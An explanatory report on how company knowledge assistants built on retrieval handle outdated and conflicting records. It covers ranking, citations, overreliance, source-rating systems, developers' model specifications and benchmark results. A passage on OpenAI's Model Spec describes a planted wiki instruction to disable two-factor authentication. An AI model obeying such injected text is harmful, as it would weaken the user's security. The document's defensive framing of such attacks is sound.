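# How AI assistants should signal source reliability when they answer from messy company documents

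## How an assistant answers from company records

A company knowledge assistant is a chat program that answers employees' questions from the firm's own files. Most use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a search system finds passages in the company's documents, and a large language model writes an answer from them. ChatGPT can search a firm's Slack channels, SharePoint folders and Google Drive, and according to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, every response comes with citations and the snippets behind them. Microsoft 365 Copilot similarly draws on emails, files, chats and meetings. Older search engines listed documents for employees to open and compare, whereas an assistant writes one paragraph and can leave out disagreements among the documents.

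Every section uses the same invented example. An employee asks the assistant how many days of unused annual leave carry over into next year, and the company's files contain three answers.

| Record | Carry-over limit | Standing | Ranking rule that may favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee handbook, 2022 | 10 days | Superseded, still in the search index | Similarity to the question |
| HR policy page | 5 days | HR approved it in January 2025 | Authority |
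| Chat message, last week | "everything this year" | Unknown: perhaps a rumour, perhaps a real exception | Recency |

The best-supported answer is 5 days, along with a suggestion to ask HR because of the chat message. Whether the employee gets that answer depends on how much information about each record remains by the time the assistant replies.

### Indexing and splitting

If a collection of documents is small, a developer can paste all of it into the model's prompt, and no search is needed. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* puts the limit for this at about 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 500 pages. Company records are usually far larger, so software first builds an index of them that the assistant can search.

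Indexing starts with the text of each file, but facts about the file may be stored elsewhere or not recorded at all. The storage system usually has the author, the folder and the time of the last edit, while a draft banner may be in the text itself. People in HR may know that the HR page replaced the handbook without anyone having written it down. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, describes a scheme in which a file can have up to 16 attributes of at most 256 characters each, and searches can filter on them. An attribute for approval status exists only if somebody at the company fills one in.

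The software then cuts each document into passages. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens per passage, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. A 10,000-token handbook becomes 24 passages, and only the first includes the line "Valid for 2022" from the top of the document. A passage about leave, deep in the handbook, no longer shows which year it applies to. In a similar example from Anthropic, a sentence in a financial filing about revenue growing 3% over the previous quarter no longer identifies the company or the quarter once it is separated from the rest of the filing.

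One repair, used by Anthropic, is to have a language model write 50 to 100 tokens of context for each passage and put them in front of it before indexing. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simpler one, in which the developer writes the known facts about a document as a fixed header on every passage. Both preserve what was known on the day of indexing. Amin (2026) objects in *Beyond Similarity Search* that facts about enterprise documents keep changing afterwards, and that reprocessing every passage after each change is impractical. In the leave example, the handbook was no longer in force once HR approved its new page in January 2025, although the handbook's text had not changed. A header written in 2022 would still mark the handbook as current.

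### Searching and ranking

To make the passages searchable by meaning, an embedding model converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the employee's question in the same way. The system then compares the question's vector **A** with each passage's vector **B**, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos θ = (**A** · **B**) / (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖)

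The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The calculation uses only the two vectors, so a document's date or approval can affect the score only if the passage's wording reflects it. Amin likewise points out that a passage's meaning does not include which company it belongs to.

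In the leave example, the handbook may well rank first. Its full sentence about carrying over unused annual leave closely matches the question, while the HR page might have only "Carry-over: 5" and the chat message might not contain the word "leave". Many systems add a keyword search, which is good at finding exact strings such as error codes, but it doesn't lower the handbook's rank because the handbook contains all the right keywords.

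*Knowledge Graph RAG* (Chakraborty and Guha, 2026) works through a harder case with sample construction documents. A 2020 base contract requires Grade 25 concrete. A 2022 amendment deletes that clause and requires Grade 30, and a 2024 addendum deletes the amendment and requires Grade 40 for the station box. All three passages closely match a question about the grade of concrete. Chakraborty and Guha conclude that ordinary retrieval practically guarantees a wrong or conflicting answer. That seems too strong here, because the later passages explicitly delete the earlier ones, and a capable model that receives all three could work out which grade applies. The records in the leave example don't offer that help, because none of them mentions another.

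After the first search, many systems apply a reranker, a second model that also scores each candidate's relevance to the question. Anthropic's version takes the top 150 passages and keeps 20. Developers can add other rules, such as a preference for new material, which would move the chat message to the top, or for approved pages, which would move the HR page up if its approval status is still attached at this stage. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as ranking company sources "by recency and quality", but does not define quality in its announcement, and the newest source in this example is also the one whose standing is least certain.

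The search step then passes its results to the language model or to the program that runs it. According to Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data*, the reference page for the search service that developers can build on, each file in the results comes with a web address, one or more text extracts, usually a relevance score for each extract and, for some sources, a confidentiality label. The service returns other metadata only if the developer asks for it. For SharePoint and OneDrive files, a developer can filter by author, title, folder path and time of last modification, among other properties, but not by approval status or version. A company can work around this by keeping approved policies in one folder and searching only there. This workaround is fragile because if the filter has a syntax error, the query runs without it and the search includes the old handbook again.

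The relevance scores are easy to mistake for probabilities. In one of Microsoft's examples, a question about setting up the corporate network connection returns extracts from two documents by two authors, with top scores of about 0.84 and 0.76. Microsoft's overview of the same service defines the score as the cosine similarity between question and extract, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't indicate which document is in force.

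### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The language model now receives the question, the selected passages and some instructions from the developer. If the passages arrive without dates or owners, the model can judge them only by their wording. If they give different numbers, it may pick one, blend two, or report that the records disagree. Even with full metadata, it may ignore the dates or assume the newest record is valid.

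To add citations, the program typically gives each passage a label, the model writes the label beside the sentence the passage supports, and the interface turns the label into a link. The link identifies the file, and opening it can also recover much of the information that earlier steps dropped. For example, an employee who opens the handbook will find "2022" on its cover. But the employee has to click the link to see that date, and the cover will not show that a newer page exists.

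OpenAI and Microsoft both leave the final check of an answer to the user. OpenAI's help page *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* tells users to review the answer and any source links before relying on the information. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* warns that answers may be outdated when a user points Copilot to an earlier version of a file, and suggests asking Copilot to confirm the publication date. But an employee who doesn't know that two versions exist has little reason to ask.

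### What is wrong with company records

The pipeline would do less harm if company files were tidy. IBM's *The hidden costs of knowledge fragmentation* reports that 65% of employees call the guidelines governing their work outdated, but this figure comes from a marketing page that gives no sample or method, so it indicates little more than a common complaint. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture, using about 500,000 documents that a language model generated for an imaginary technology company in proportions meant to resemble those of real firms. Roughly four-fifths of the documents are chat and email. There are 275,000 Slack documents and only 5,000 wiki and reference pages.

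With those proportions, most of what an assistant searches is informal chat. People guess and joke in chat, and they announce decisions that they later reverse. But some messages are the only record of a real decision, so a company cannot simply exclude chat. Sun and colleagues concede that their generated threads lack the tangents and misunderstandings of actual Slack conversations.

Superseded documents, such as the handbook, were once correct and are often as polished as the documents that replaced them. OpenAI notes that search results may include content from a removed file for a short period. Drafts are also hard to distinguish from current policy, because a draft can match the final version almost word for word and differ only in the number that matters.

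Duplicate files make these errors worse. Sun and colleagues planted near-duplicates in their collection with specific facts changed, sometimes in a different application from the original. Suppose four teams at the invented company had each saved the 2022 handbook in their own folder. The search might return four passages with "10 days" and one with "5 days", and a model or a reader could mistake the four copies for independent sources that agree. Sun and colleagues also moved files into wrong but plausible folders, which makes a file's location a less reliable sign of its authority.

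When a page has no owner or date, it is unclear whom to ask about it or whether it is more recent than other pages. The time of last modification is a poor substitute for the date a rule took effect, because correcting a spelling mistake in the handbook can make it look like the company's newest policy document.

An assistant may also fail to find a rule because HR never wrote it down or because the search cannot reach the document. Microsoft's service does not search images, and it finds text inside tables only in Word and PowerPoint files, so it would miss a carry-over limit in a PDF table. ChatGPT and Copilot also search only the files that the person asking has permission to open. This protects confidential files, but it means two colleagues can ask the same question and get answers from different records. When Copilot finds no relevant source, it may give a more general answer, according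 to Microsoft. For a question about leave, that could mean describing common practice elsewhere instead of the company's rule.

### Four things a signal can refer to

Suppose the assistant replies, "You can carry over 10 days," and links to the handbook. A "verified" badge beside that sentence could mean at least four things.

Source reliability could refer to provenance, meaning the document, passage, author, date, version and approval status behind a statement. *PROV-DM*, published by the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Someone still has to make that assessment, because an assistant can accurately cite "Employee handbook, 2022" as the source of a wrong answer.

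Groundedness is narrower and concerns only whether the cited passage supports the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for it. A statement *s*, read as of a given time, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*." The sentence "According to the 2022 handbook, employees can carry over 10 days" is true, so the reply passes the test even though it is wrong about the rule in force. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of the test's scope and wrote that judging factuality would need a separate measure of source quality.

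An answer can also be correct but unsupported by its citation, as it would be if the assistant answered "5 days" and linked to the handbook. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) likewise distinguishes correct but ungrounded responses from grounded but incorrect ones. A checker that only compares the answer with its citation would approve the wrong reply and reject the right one.

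Source reliability is how likely a document is to be correct and in force for the question asked. It therefore depends on both the document and the question. For a dispute over leave from 2023, for example, the handbook may be the best source the company has, so permanently labeling it "reliable" or "unreliable" would mislead someone.

Answer confidence is the probability, stated or implied, that the assistant's answer is correct. "You can carry over 10 days" contains no number but implies near certainty. Confidence can be low even when the source is excellent. For instance, the HR page may list different limits for full-time and part-time staff, and the employee may not have said which applies. A stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches the share of answers given at that confidence that turn out right.

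### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

A reliability signal is meant to change what the employee does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on people who make decisions with AI advice and separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An employee may distrust the assistant but still book a holiday based on its answer because HR is slow to reply. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces both concepts to older research on automation, where they were called misuse and disuse.

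Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, which requires telling them apart. If an assistant answers eight out of ten questions correctly and an employee accepts all ten answers, the employee gets eight right answers without having distinguished them from the two wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis describe such a user as merely complying with the system.

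Researchers also differ on whom to count as overreliant. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who first decide correctly, then receive wrong advice and switch. This strict definition includes an employee who remembered the 5-day limit but accepted the assistant's answer of 10 days instead, and excludes one who did not know the limit and believed the assistant. People mostly consult a company assistant because they do not know the answer, so the strict definition leaves out the most common way a superseded handbook causes harm. The broader definition, which counts anyone who accepts a wrong answer, includes both employees.

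## Why fluent answers are believed, and what a source signal must do

An employee who doesn't know the carry-over limit has to judge the answer "You can carry over 10 days" by something other than its accuracy, such as how easy it is to read. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency", and their experiments suggest that people treat it as evidence that a text is true.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

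The research began with *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), in which students rated plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students grew more confident in the statements that were repeated in every session, whether true or false. But a repeated statement is familiar as well as easy to read, so Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied only legibility, showing statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or faded into it. Participants judged the legible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the faint ones true about as often as chance would predict.

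Wording has a similar effect. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people rated "Woes unite foes" a more accurate description of human behaviour than "Woes unite enemies", which makes the same claim without the rhyme. The rhyme's advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate the claim from its phrasing.

Believing fluent statements can be a reasonable habit. Unkelbach (2007) argued in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people learn from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. After practice in which the easy statements were the false ones, his participants leaned towards calling easy statements false. In a company, polish has probably been a fair clue to reliability too, since a policy page that several people have edited usually reads better than a guess typed into a chat. An assistant makes polish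 a poor clue because it writes equally good prose from an approved page, an old handbook or a rumour.

These experiments used isolated trivia, with nothing at stake and no way to look anything up. The effects are also modest. *The Truth About the Truth*, a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), put the effect of repetition at somewhat under half a standard deviation. The experiments make it plausible that readers give polished answers too much credit, but measuring how much requires experiments with language-model explanations.

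### Trusting as not checking

Readers use other shortcuts too. *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* (Metzger, Flanagin and Medders, 2010) reports on focus groups about how people decide what to believe on the web. Participants said they relied on a site's reputation, other people's endorsements and agreement among several sites, and they seldom described laborious checking. An assistant can mislead people who use any of these shortcuts. They may go by the reputation of the assistant or the employer instead of the handbook's, and agreement among sources means little if four teams saved copies of the same file.

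Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, argue that a citation makes an answer look as if some source backs it. They draw on social proof, the principle that people take others' behaviour as a guide to their own. Citations fit this principle only loosely, because whoever wrote the 2022 handbook endorsed a rule for 2022 and has never seen the assistant's answer. The assistant also chose the citation, so the apparent endorsement comes partly from the system the reader is trying to judge.

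Their other idea comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) described trust as letting someone else look after something you care about, with some discretion over how they do it. Ding and colleagues read this as "anti-monitoring", meaning that the more people trust someone, the less they watch them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of watching the repair.

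On this account, a citation raises trust because readers could check it, even if they never do, and those who do open it probably already had doubts. Ding and colleagues' own experiment found the predicted link between checking and lower trust. In a company, an employee who believes the assistant's 10-day answer is therefore the least likely to click through and see "2022" on the cover. The assistant has to show any fact that might change this employee's mind where they will see it without clicking.

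Not checking an answer is still weak evidence of trusting it, since people short of time also act on answers they doubt. It is also sometimes reasonable, because an assistant saves little work if people have to check every answer. A source signal can help them decide which answers to check.

### When a signal is worth having

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, and that the assistant shows a warning, such as "an older document may have been replaced", on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The warning then appears on 6 wrong answers and 9 right ones, so an answer with a warning has a 6 in 15, or 40%, chance of being wrong. Among the 85 answers without a warning, 4 are wrong, or about 5%.

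Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong, and it attaches a citation to 90% of its wrong answers and 95% of its right ones. Of every 100 answers, an average of 94.5 will have citations, and 9 of those will be wrong. A cited answer therefore has about a 9.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for answers overall, so the citation gives the reader almost no information about whether the answer is right.

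Both results come from Bayes' rule. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers that carry the signal and *f* the share of right answers that carry it, then

P(wrong | signal) = *e·h* / (*e·h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*)

A signal's usefulness depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*, which is 6 for the warning and about 0.95 for the citation. If the ratio is exactly 1, the signal carries no information about errors, however much readers like seeing it.

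A change in the probability of error matters only if it changes what the reader does. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and always finds any error, while a missed error takes 60 minutes to sort out. Checking an answer with probability *p* of being wrong saves 60*p* minutes on average and takes 5, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 5/60, or about 8%. With no signal, the chance of error is 10%, so the reader should check every answer. The citation doesn't change this, but the warning lets the reader skip the 85 answers that don't carry it.

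| What the reader does | Minutes lost per 100 answers | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 600 | 10 |
| Checks everything | 500 | 0 |
| Checks only answers with a warning | 315 | 4 |
| Checks only answers without a citation | about 568 | 9 |

The policy that takes the least total time misses four errors that a reader who checked everything would have caught. That is acceptable only if a missed error really wastes 60 minutes. If it wastes more than about 106 minutes, as a payroll mistake might, even a 5% chance of error justifies a check, and the reader should check everything. If it wastes less than 12.5 minutes, even answers with warnings aren't worth checking. Citations are useful over a much narrower range. The chance of error rises to about 18% when a citation is missing, so checking only uncited answers would be better than treating all answers alike if a missed error wasted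 between roughly 28 and 52 minutes.

The assumption that a check always finds the error is the weakest part of this calculation. An employee who opens the handbook to verify "10 days" will read "10 days" there and be reassured. If checks caught only half of the errors, checking would save time only when the chance of error was above about 17%. The total time lost would then be 800 minutes if employees checked everything, which is more than if they checked nothing, and 495 minutes if they checked only answers with warnings. So a warning is more useful if it directs the reader to something that could expose the mistake, in this case the HR page or a person in HR.

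Readers may also start to ignore warnings as the assistant improves. If only 2% of answers were wrong and the warning performed as before, about 11% of answers with warnings would be wrong. That is still above the 8% threshold, so readers should still check. But roughly nine in ten warnings would now be false alarms, and readers who have checked several answers and found them correct may stop checking.

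### How other fields rate their sources

Military intelligence, government analysis and medicine had to tell readers how far to trust a source long before companies had AI assistants. NATO's Admiralty code gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A, completely reliable, to E, unreliable, and the numbers from 1, confirmed by other sources, to 5, improbable. F and 6 mean that the rater cannot judge. The handbook shows why two ratings can be better than one. HR is a dependable author, so the source might get an A or B, but the newer page makes the claim about 10 days improbable as today's rule. The chat message might be F6.

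In practice, people have trouble keeping the two ratings separate. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from a US Army exercise and found that most ratings paired matching levels, such as A with 1 or B with 2, as if the raters had made one judgement instead of two.

In *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. They showed the analysts every combination of the code's letters and numbers and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The analysts mostly sorted the levels into a good group (the top three) and a bad group (the next two), with "cannot be judged" in between. The more the letter and number diverged, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent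 each was when the same combination came up again. An outdated claim from a good author would get divergent ratings, so a company that printed "A5" beside the handbook could expect confusion even from trained readers.

American intelligence agencies describe source quality more in sentences than in codes. Under Directives 203 and 206 from the Director of National Intelligence, analysts cite their sources and describe what affects each one's quality, such as its age, access, expertise or possible bias. The directives also encourage a summary of all the sources that identifies the ones the main judgements depend on. For the leave question, such a summary might read: "HR approved the 5-day limit in January 2025. A 2022 handbook gives 10 days, and one unconfirmed chat message suggests an exception this year." This takes longer to read than a badge, but the employee learns what the problem is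 and whom to ask.

Directive 203 also sets numerical ranges for words such as "likely". *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how 924 people online interpreted statements containing these words. Their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when the statement gave no numbers and 66% when the range appeared in brackets beside the word. Putting the ranges in a pop-up or behind a link did not substantially improve the match. The experiment didn't test descriptions of sources, but most assistants also put a document's date and status behind a link.

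Medicine's GRADE system rates a body of evidence on a particular question, not a single document. Reviewers start evidence from randomised trials at "high" certainty and evidence from observational studies at "low". They then lower the rating for problems such as inconsistent results or a poor match between the patients studied and the patients in question, and can raise it for, say, a very large effect. An assistant could similarly start with the approved HR page, then lower its certainty because the chat message conflicts with it or because the page covers only full-time staff. GRADE also separates certainty from the strength of a recommendation. Doctors may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for example when the illness is fatal and the treatment is the only option. Likewise, a company assistant can firmly advise someone to ask HR before booking flights even if it is unsure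 of the limit.

Labels of this kind affect readers, though unevenly. *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information About COVID-19* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,140 Americans saw a graphic on how well eye protection prevents infection. Some versions called the evidence high quality, some called it low, and some didn't mention quality. The "low" label reduced trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no label, while the "high" label made no detectable difference. People seem to assume that evidence is good unless someone says otherwise. If employees do the same, a "verified" badge on sound answers would add little, and employees would take any answer without a warning to be sound. The study covered a single topic and measured trust and intentions, so it can't show whether labels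 would help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, includes a rule of thumb close to the calculation above: the model should convey uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". OpenAI asks for more explicit doubt when the model is less certain and when a wrong answer could do more harm. Under this rule, a 5% chance of error might need no mention in an answer about the canteen menu but deserve one in an answer about payroll.

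The 2025 edition also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging every answer is therefore a poor policy, because it makes every right answer slightly worse and has the same defect as putting a citation on every answer. But the ranking doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. If hedging a wrong answer helps nine times as much as hedging a right one hurts, the model should hedge once the chance of error passes 10%. A different ratio would change the threshold, and OpenAI leaves that judgement to the model.

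OpenAI says the model should, by default, use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "If my sources are correct" and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. Wintle and colleagues found that readers understood the words much better with numbers beside them, which counts against this default. But a badly calibrated "85%" could mislead more than "I think" does. "If my sources are correct" is the weakest of the suggested phrases for company records, because it applies to every answer and doesn't identify the source in doubt.

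One of OpenAI's worked examples comes nearer to the leave problem. When asked for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web and give an estimate of about 6.97 million, along with its date and its source, a website that elaborates United Nations data. OpenAI marks an answer as a violation if it gives the 2022 census figure, about 6.11 million, as the current population, because that figure is probably out of date. Putting the date and source in the sentence itself is good practice. The example is less helpful on choosing between sources, because the approved answer uses a recent estimate from a secondary site instead of an official count and doesn't mention that the two differ by more than 800,000 people. An assistant that learned to prefer recent secondary sources to official ones would favour last week's chat message over the HR page.

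The 2025 edition has more detailed rules about whom to obey. Instructions in text that a tool returns or a user quotes have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. In one example, an employee asks the model to follow new security procedures on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include an order to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should point out the suspicious steps and ask the employee to confirm them. It can notice the problem because the order contradicts ordinary security practice. A 10-day carry-over limit doesn't look dangerous or odd, so the same caution would not lead the model to question the handbook.

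OpenAI has since replaced this edition. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The older rules on wording are therefore best read as a detailed statement of OpenAI's thinking in 2025, especially as the rewrite removed most of the guidance on style. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar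 in philosophy and practice.

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, OpenAI says it wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these where appropriate, without making the user's decision. This bears on conflicting records, since an employee about to book a holiday based on the 10-day answer would surely want to hear about the newer HR page. But OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

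*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, relies more on judgement than on rules. It calls documents, search results and tool outputs "conversational inputs" and asks Claude to weigh them sensibly. Claude might trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and show "appropriate skepticism" towards low-quality or unreliable websites. As at OpenAI, instructions inside a document count as information, not commands. If someone shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on the guidance of the people it works for.

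This advice works best when poor quality is visible. A model could be sensibly sceptical of the 2022 handbook and still find nothing wrong with it. However, Anthropic lets the business that deploys Claude supply its own information and instructions, which Claude should generally follow where they have a plausible business reason. A company could use these to state that approved HR pages override older handbooks, and that chat messages may reveal an exception but cannot establish one.

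The constitution also treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code without learning to write it. Most employees would likewise be happy to rely on an assistant for the leave rule. But few would endorse that reliance if the assistant had both an outdated handbook and the document HR had replaced it with, and mentioned only the handbook.

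## Benchmark tests with outdated and contradictory records

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to weigh documents sensibly and to mention doubts that matter. Researchers test this by planting bad records in a collection, asking questions whose answers they know, and scoring the replies. The scores cover three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

In the leave example, an assistant detects the conflict if it recognizes that the handbook and the HR page give different limits. It resolves the conflict if it chooses 5 days, the limit in force. It discloses the conflict if it tells the employee that an older handbook gives 10 days and that there may be an exception, based on a chat message. An assistant that answers "You can carry over 5 days" has resolved the conflict without disclosing it. If it answers "The records disagree, but 10 days looks right", it has disclosed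 the conflict but resolved it wrongly.

Researchers measure resolution by comparing the model's answer with the known right one, and disclosure by checking whether the answer mentions the conflict between documents. Detection is harder to measure because it happens inside the model, so researchers either read the model's written reasoning or ask it directly whether the documents conflict.

### Finding the document in force

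A model can't choose the HR page if the search returns only the handbook. The collection that Sun and colleagues generated for their imaginary company comes with 500 questions, 20 of which concern a document that supersedes another. A language model drafted each of these 20 from a document and its planted near-duplicate, so that answering requires working out which is current. The reference answers include negative facts, which are used to detect replies that give only the outdated version.

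GPT-5.4 answered the questions using three search methods: keyword search, embedding search, and an agent that browsed the files with command-line tools. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers.

| Search method | Correct answers, superseded-document questions | Share of needed documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 90% | 82.5% |
| File-browsing agent | 80% | 72.5% |
| Embedding search | 60% | 55% |

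The same model wrote every answer, and it was more accurate when it received a larger share of the documents it needed. Embedding search did worst on these questions and on the benchmark as a whole. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models handle company jargon poorly because they are trained mostly on public text. However, there were only 20 questions, and the gap between keyword search and the agent is just two answers.

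These figures measure how well the assistants resolved conflicts between records. Sun and colleagues removed citations before grading and told the grader to be lenient about extra context, so an answer could count as correct whether or not it mentioned the older rule.

*LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested AI models both when the current and outdated documents were available and when the current one was missing. It used 80 invented company policies, each with a current and a superseded document, and asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each policy in three phrasings. When the search returned conflicting documents, the models succeeded about 90% of the time, the same as when there was no conflict. They never succeeded when the index was out of date and lacked the current policy.

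That zero follows from the scoring, because success required finding the current document and Shams counted declining to answer as a failure. The models rarely presented the old rule as current. Under the stricter of two settings, only 15 of 2,160 runs failed with the model citing the documents it had retrieved. But when the system supplied text from the wrong user session, about 78% of runs produced a cited but wrong answer, such as 30 days instead of 45, that would have passed a check on citations alone.

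The benchmark also measures how much status labels help a search system. The search ranked the needed document first for 90% of questions when it used each document's status and year, and for 48% when it didn't. Real companies seldom have such complete labels. The labels also included a field containing the answer from that version of the document. Shams has since removed the field, but the 90% success rate may be too high for ordinary files.

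### Old versions left in the index

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing old versions from the index solves the problem. The paper presents a system, developed by Sulpovar's company, that gives AI agents only approved, current documents.

One benchmark test used a small set of invented technical documents and archived versions of six of them. Each archived version contradicted the current one on five facts, which gave 30 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers. Sonnet got 29 right when the system selected current documents by their tags, 28 when keyword search covered both current and archived versions, and 27 when keyword search covered only current ones.

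The index with outdated documents scored one question higher than the clean one. That difference is too small to mean much, but the result doesn't support the idea that cleaning the index improved accuracy here. Sulpovar and colleagues also warn against reading much into the totals.

In one failure, the model was asked which error format the company's programming interfaces use, received an archived standard, and confidently described the retired format. In another, it was asked what defines a "SEV1" incident, received three irrelevant documents, and replied that they didn't contain the answer. The pass rate counts these failures equally, but the first reply gives an employee a wrong rule, while the second sends them to look elsewhere. Tag-based selection avoided the incident failure because the tags "runbook" and "incident" led to the right document, not because it excluded old versions.

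In a further experiment, Sulpovar and colleagues put 50 questions to an embedding search over 1,060 invented documents, 20 times each. For 40 of the questions, the search did not return the same set of documents every time, which suggests that a single run can miss some of the risk. They had rebuilt the index in a different order between some runs and chosen a fast, less exact search setting, so results may vary less in ordinary use. Still, an employee could get the handbook one day and the HR page the next, even though neither document had changed.

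Removing old versions also does harm when someone needs one. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) includes 100 questions about 34 documents from open-source software projects, and many of the questions depend on the version. One question is how stable a particular function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. An ordinary search also returns passages about versions 14 and 16 that are almost identical except for the stability label, and the function is labelled deprecated in version 16.

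With the best of three models, ordinary RAG answered 58% of all questions correctly and 55% of the 20 questions about the content of a named version. A system that recorded each passage's version and used it to restrict the search scored 90% and 100%. Both approaches did worse on ten questions about changes that no changelog recorded, such as when a function disappeared. Ordinary RAG answered at most one of these correctly, and the version-aware system answered six. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the researchers reviewed the grading by hand.

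The Node.js questions are easier than many real questions about company records because they name the version. An employee asking about leave carried over from 2023 gives a date, and the system that Huwiler and colleagues built can't match calendar dates to versions. It also relies on the version appearing in a document's first pages. Most employees will give neither a version nor a date, so the assistant will have to work out which document applies. Methods that weight sources by reliability are aimed at that problem.

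### Questions the records cannot answer

Sometimes the right reply is that the files don't contain the answer. Sun and colleagues created 20 questions of this kind by having an agent read a group of related documents and write a plausible question just outside what they covered. GPT-5.4 acknowledged the gap on all 20, whichever search method it used. This is a good result, but the sample is so small that a system that wrongly answered one such question in ten would still have about a 12% chance of a perfect score.

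Results were much worse in *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate test by the telecoms company China Mobile despite the similar name. It pairs 491 real queries from the operational logs of companies in China with retrieved documents that are irrelevant, insufficient or contradictory. In 227 cases with insufficient documents, the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer 42.7% of the time, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, 6.6%.

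Several differences could explain the gap. GPT-5.4 was not among the 13 models, many of which date from 2025. Each query came with about eight instructions on things like role, format and length, which may have pushed the models towards a full answer. Miao and colleagues also counted any answer from the model's general knowledge as a failure, even if it was true. That rule is strict for general facts but right for the leave question, where an answer based on common practice elsewhere could easily be wrong.

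### Acknowledging a contradiction and acting on it

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant that mentions a contradiction has also taken it into account. Each test was a conversation of four questions. In one, a user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then asks whether high doses are safe, then says the sources seem contradictory and asks which are correct, and finally asks what dose to take. The documents from each search stay in the prompt for the rest of the conversation. The researchers added misleading sentences to 30% of the documents, such as a false claim that the World Health Organization had confirmed complete safety.

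A model was counted as acknowledging the contradiction if its third reply contained words such as "however" or "conflicting". A small language model rated the danger of the final reply from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 counted as dangerous. Of the four small models tested, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the contradiction most often, in 51% of conversations, and gave dangerous final advice in 67%. Mistral-7B acknowledged it in 12% and gave dangerous advice in 18%. Acknowledging the contradiction made no reliable difference to the danger of the final advice for any of the four models. Human raters found the same, with differences of about 2 percentage points at most.

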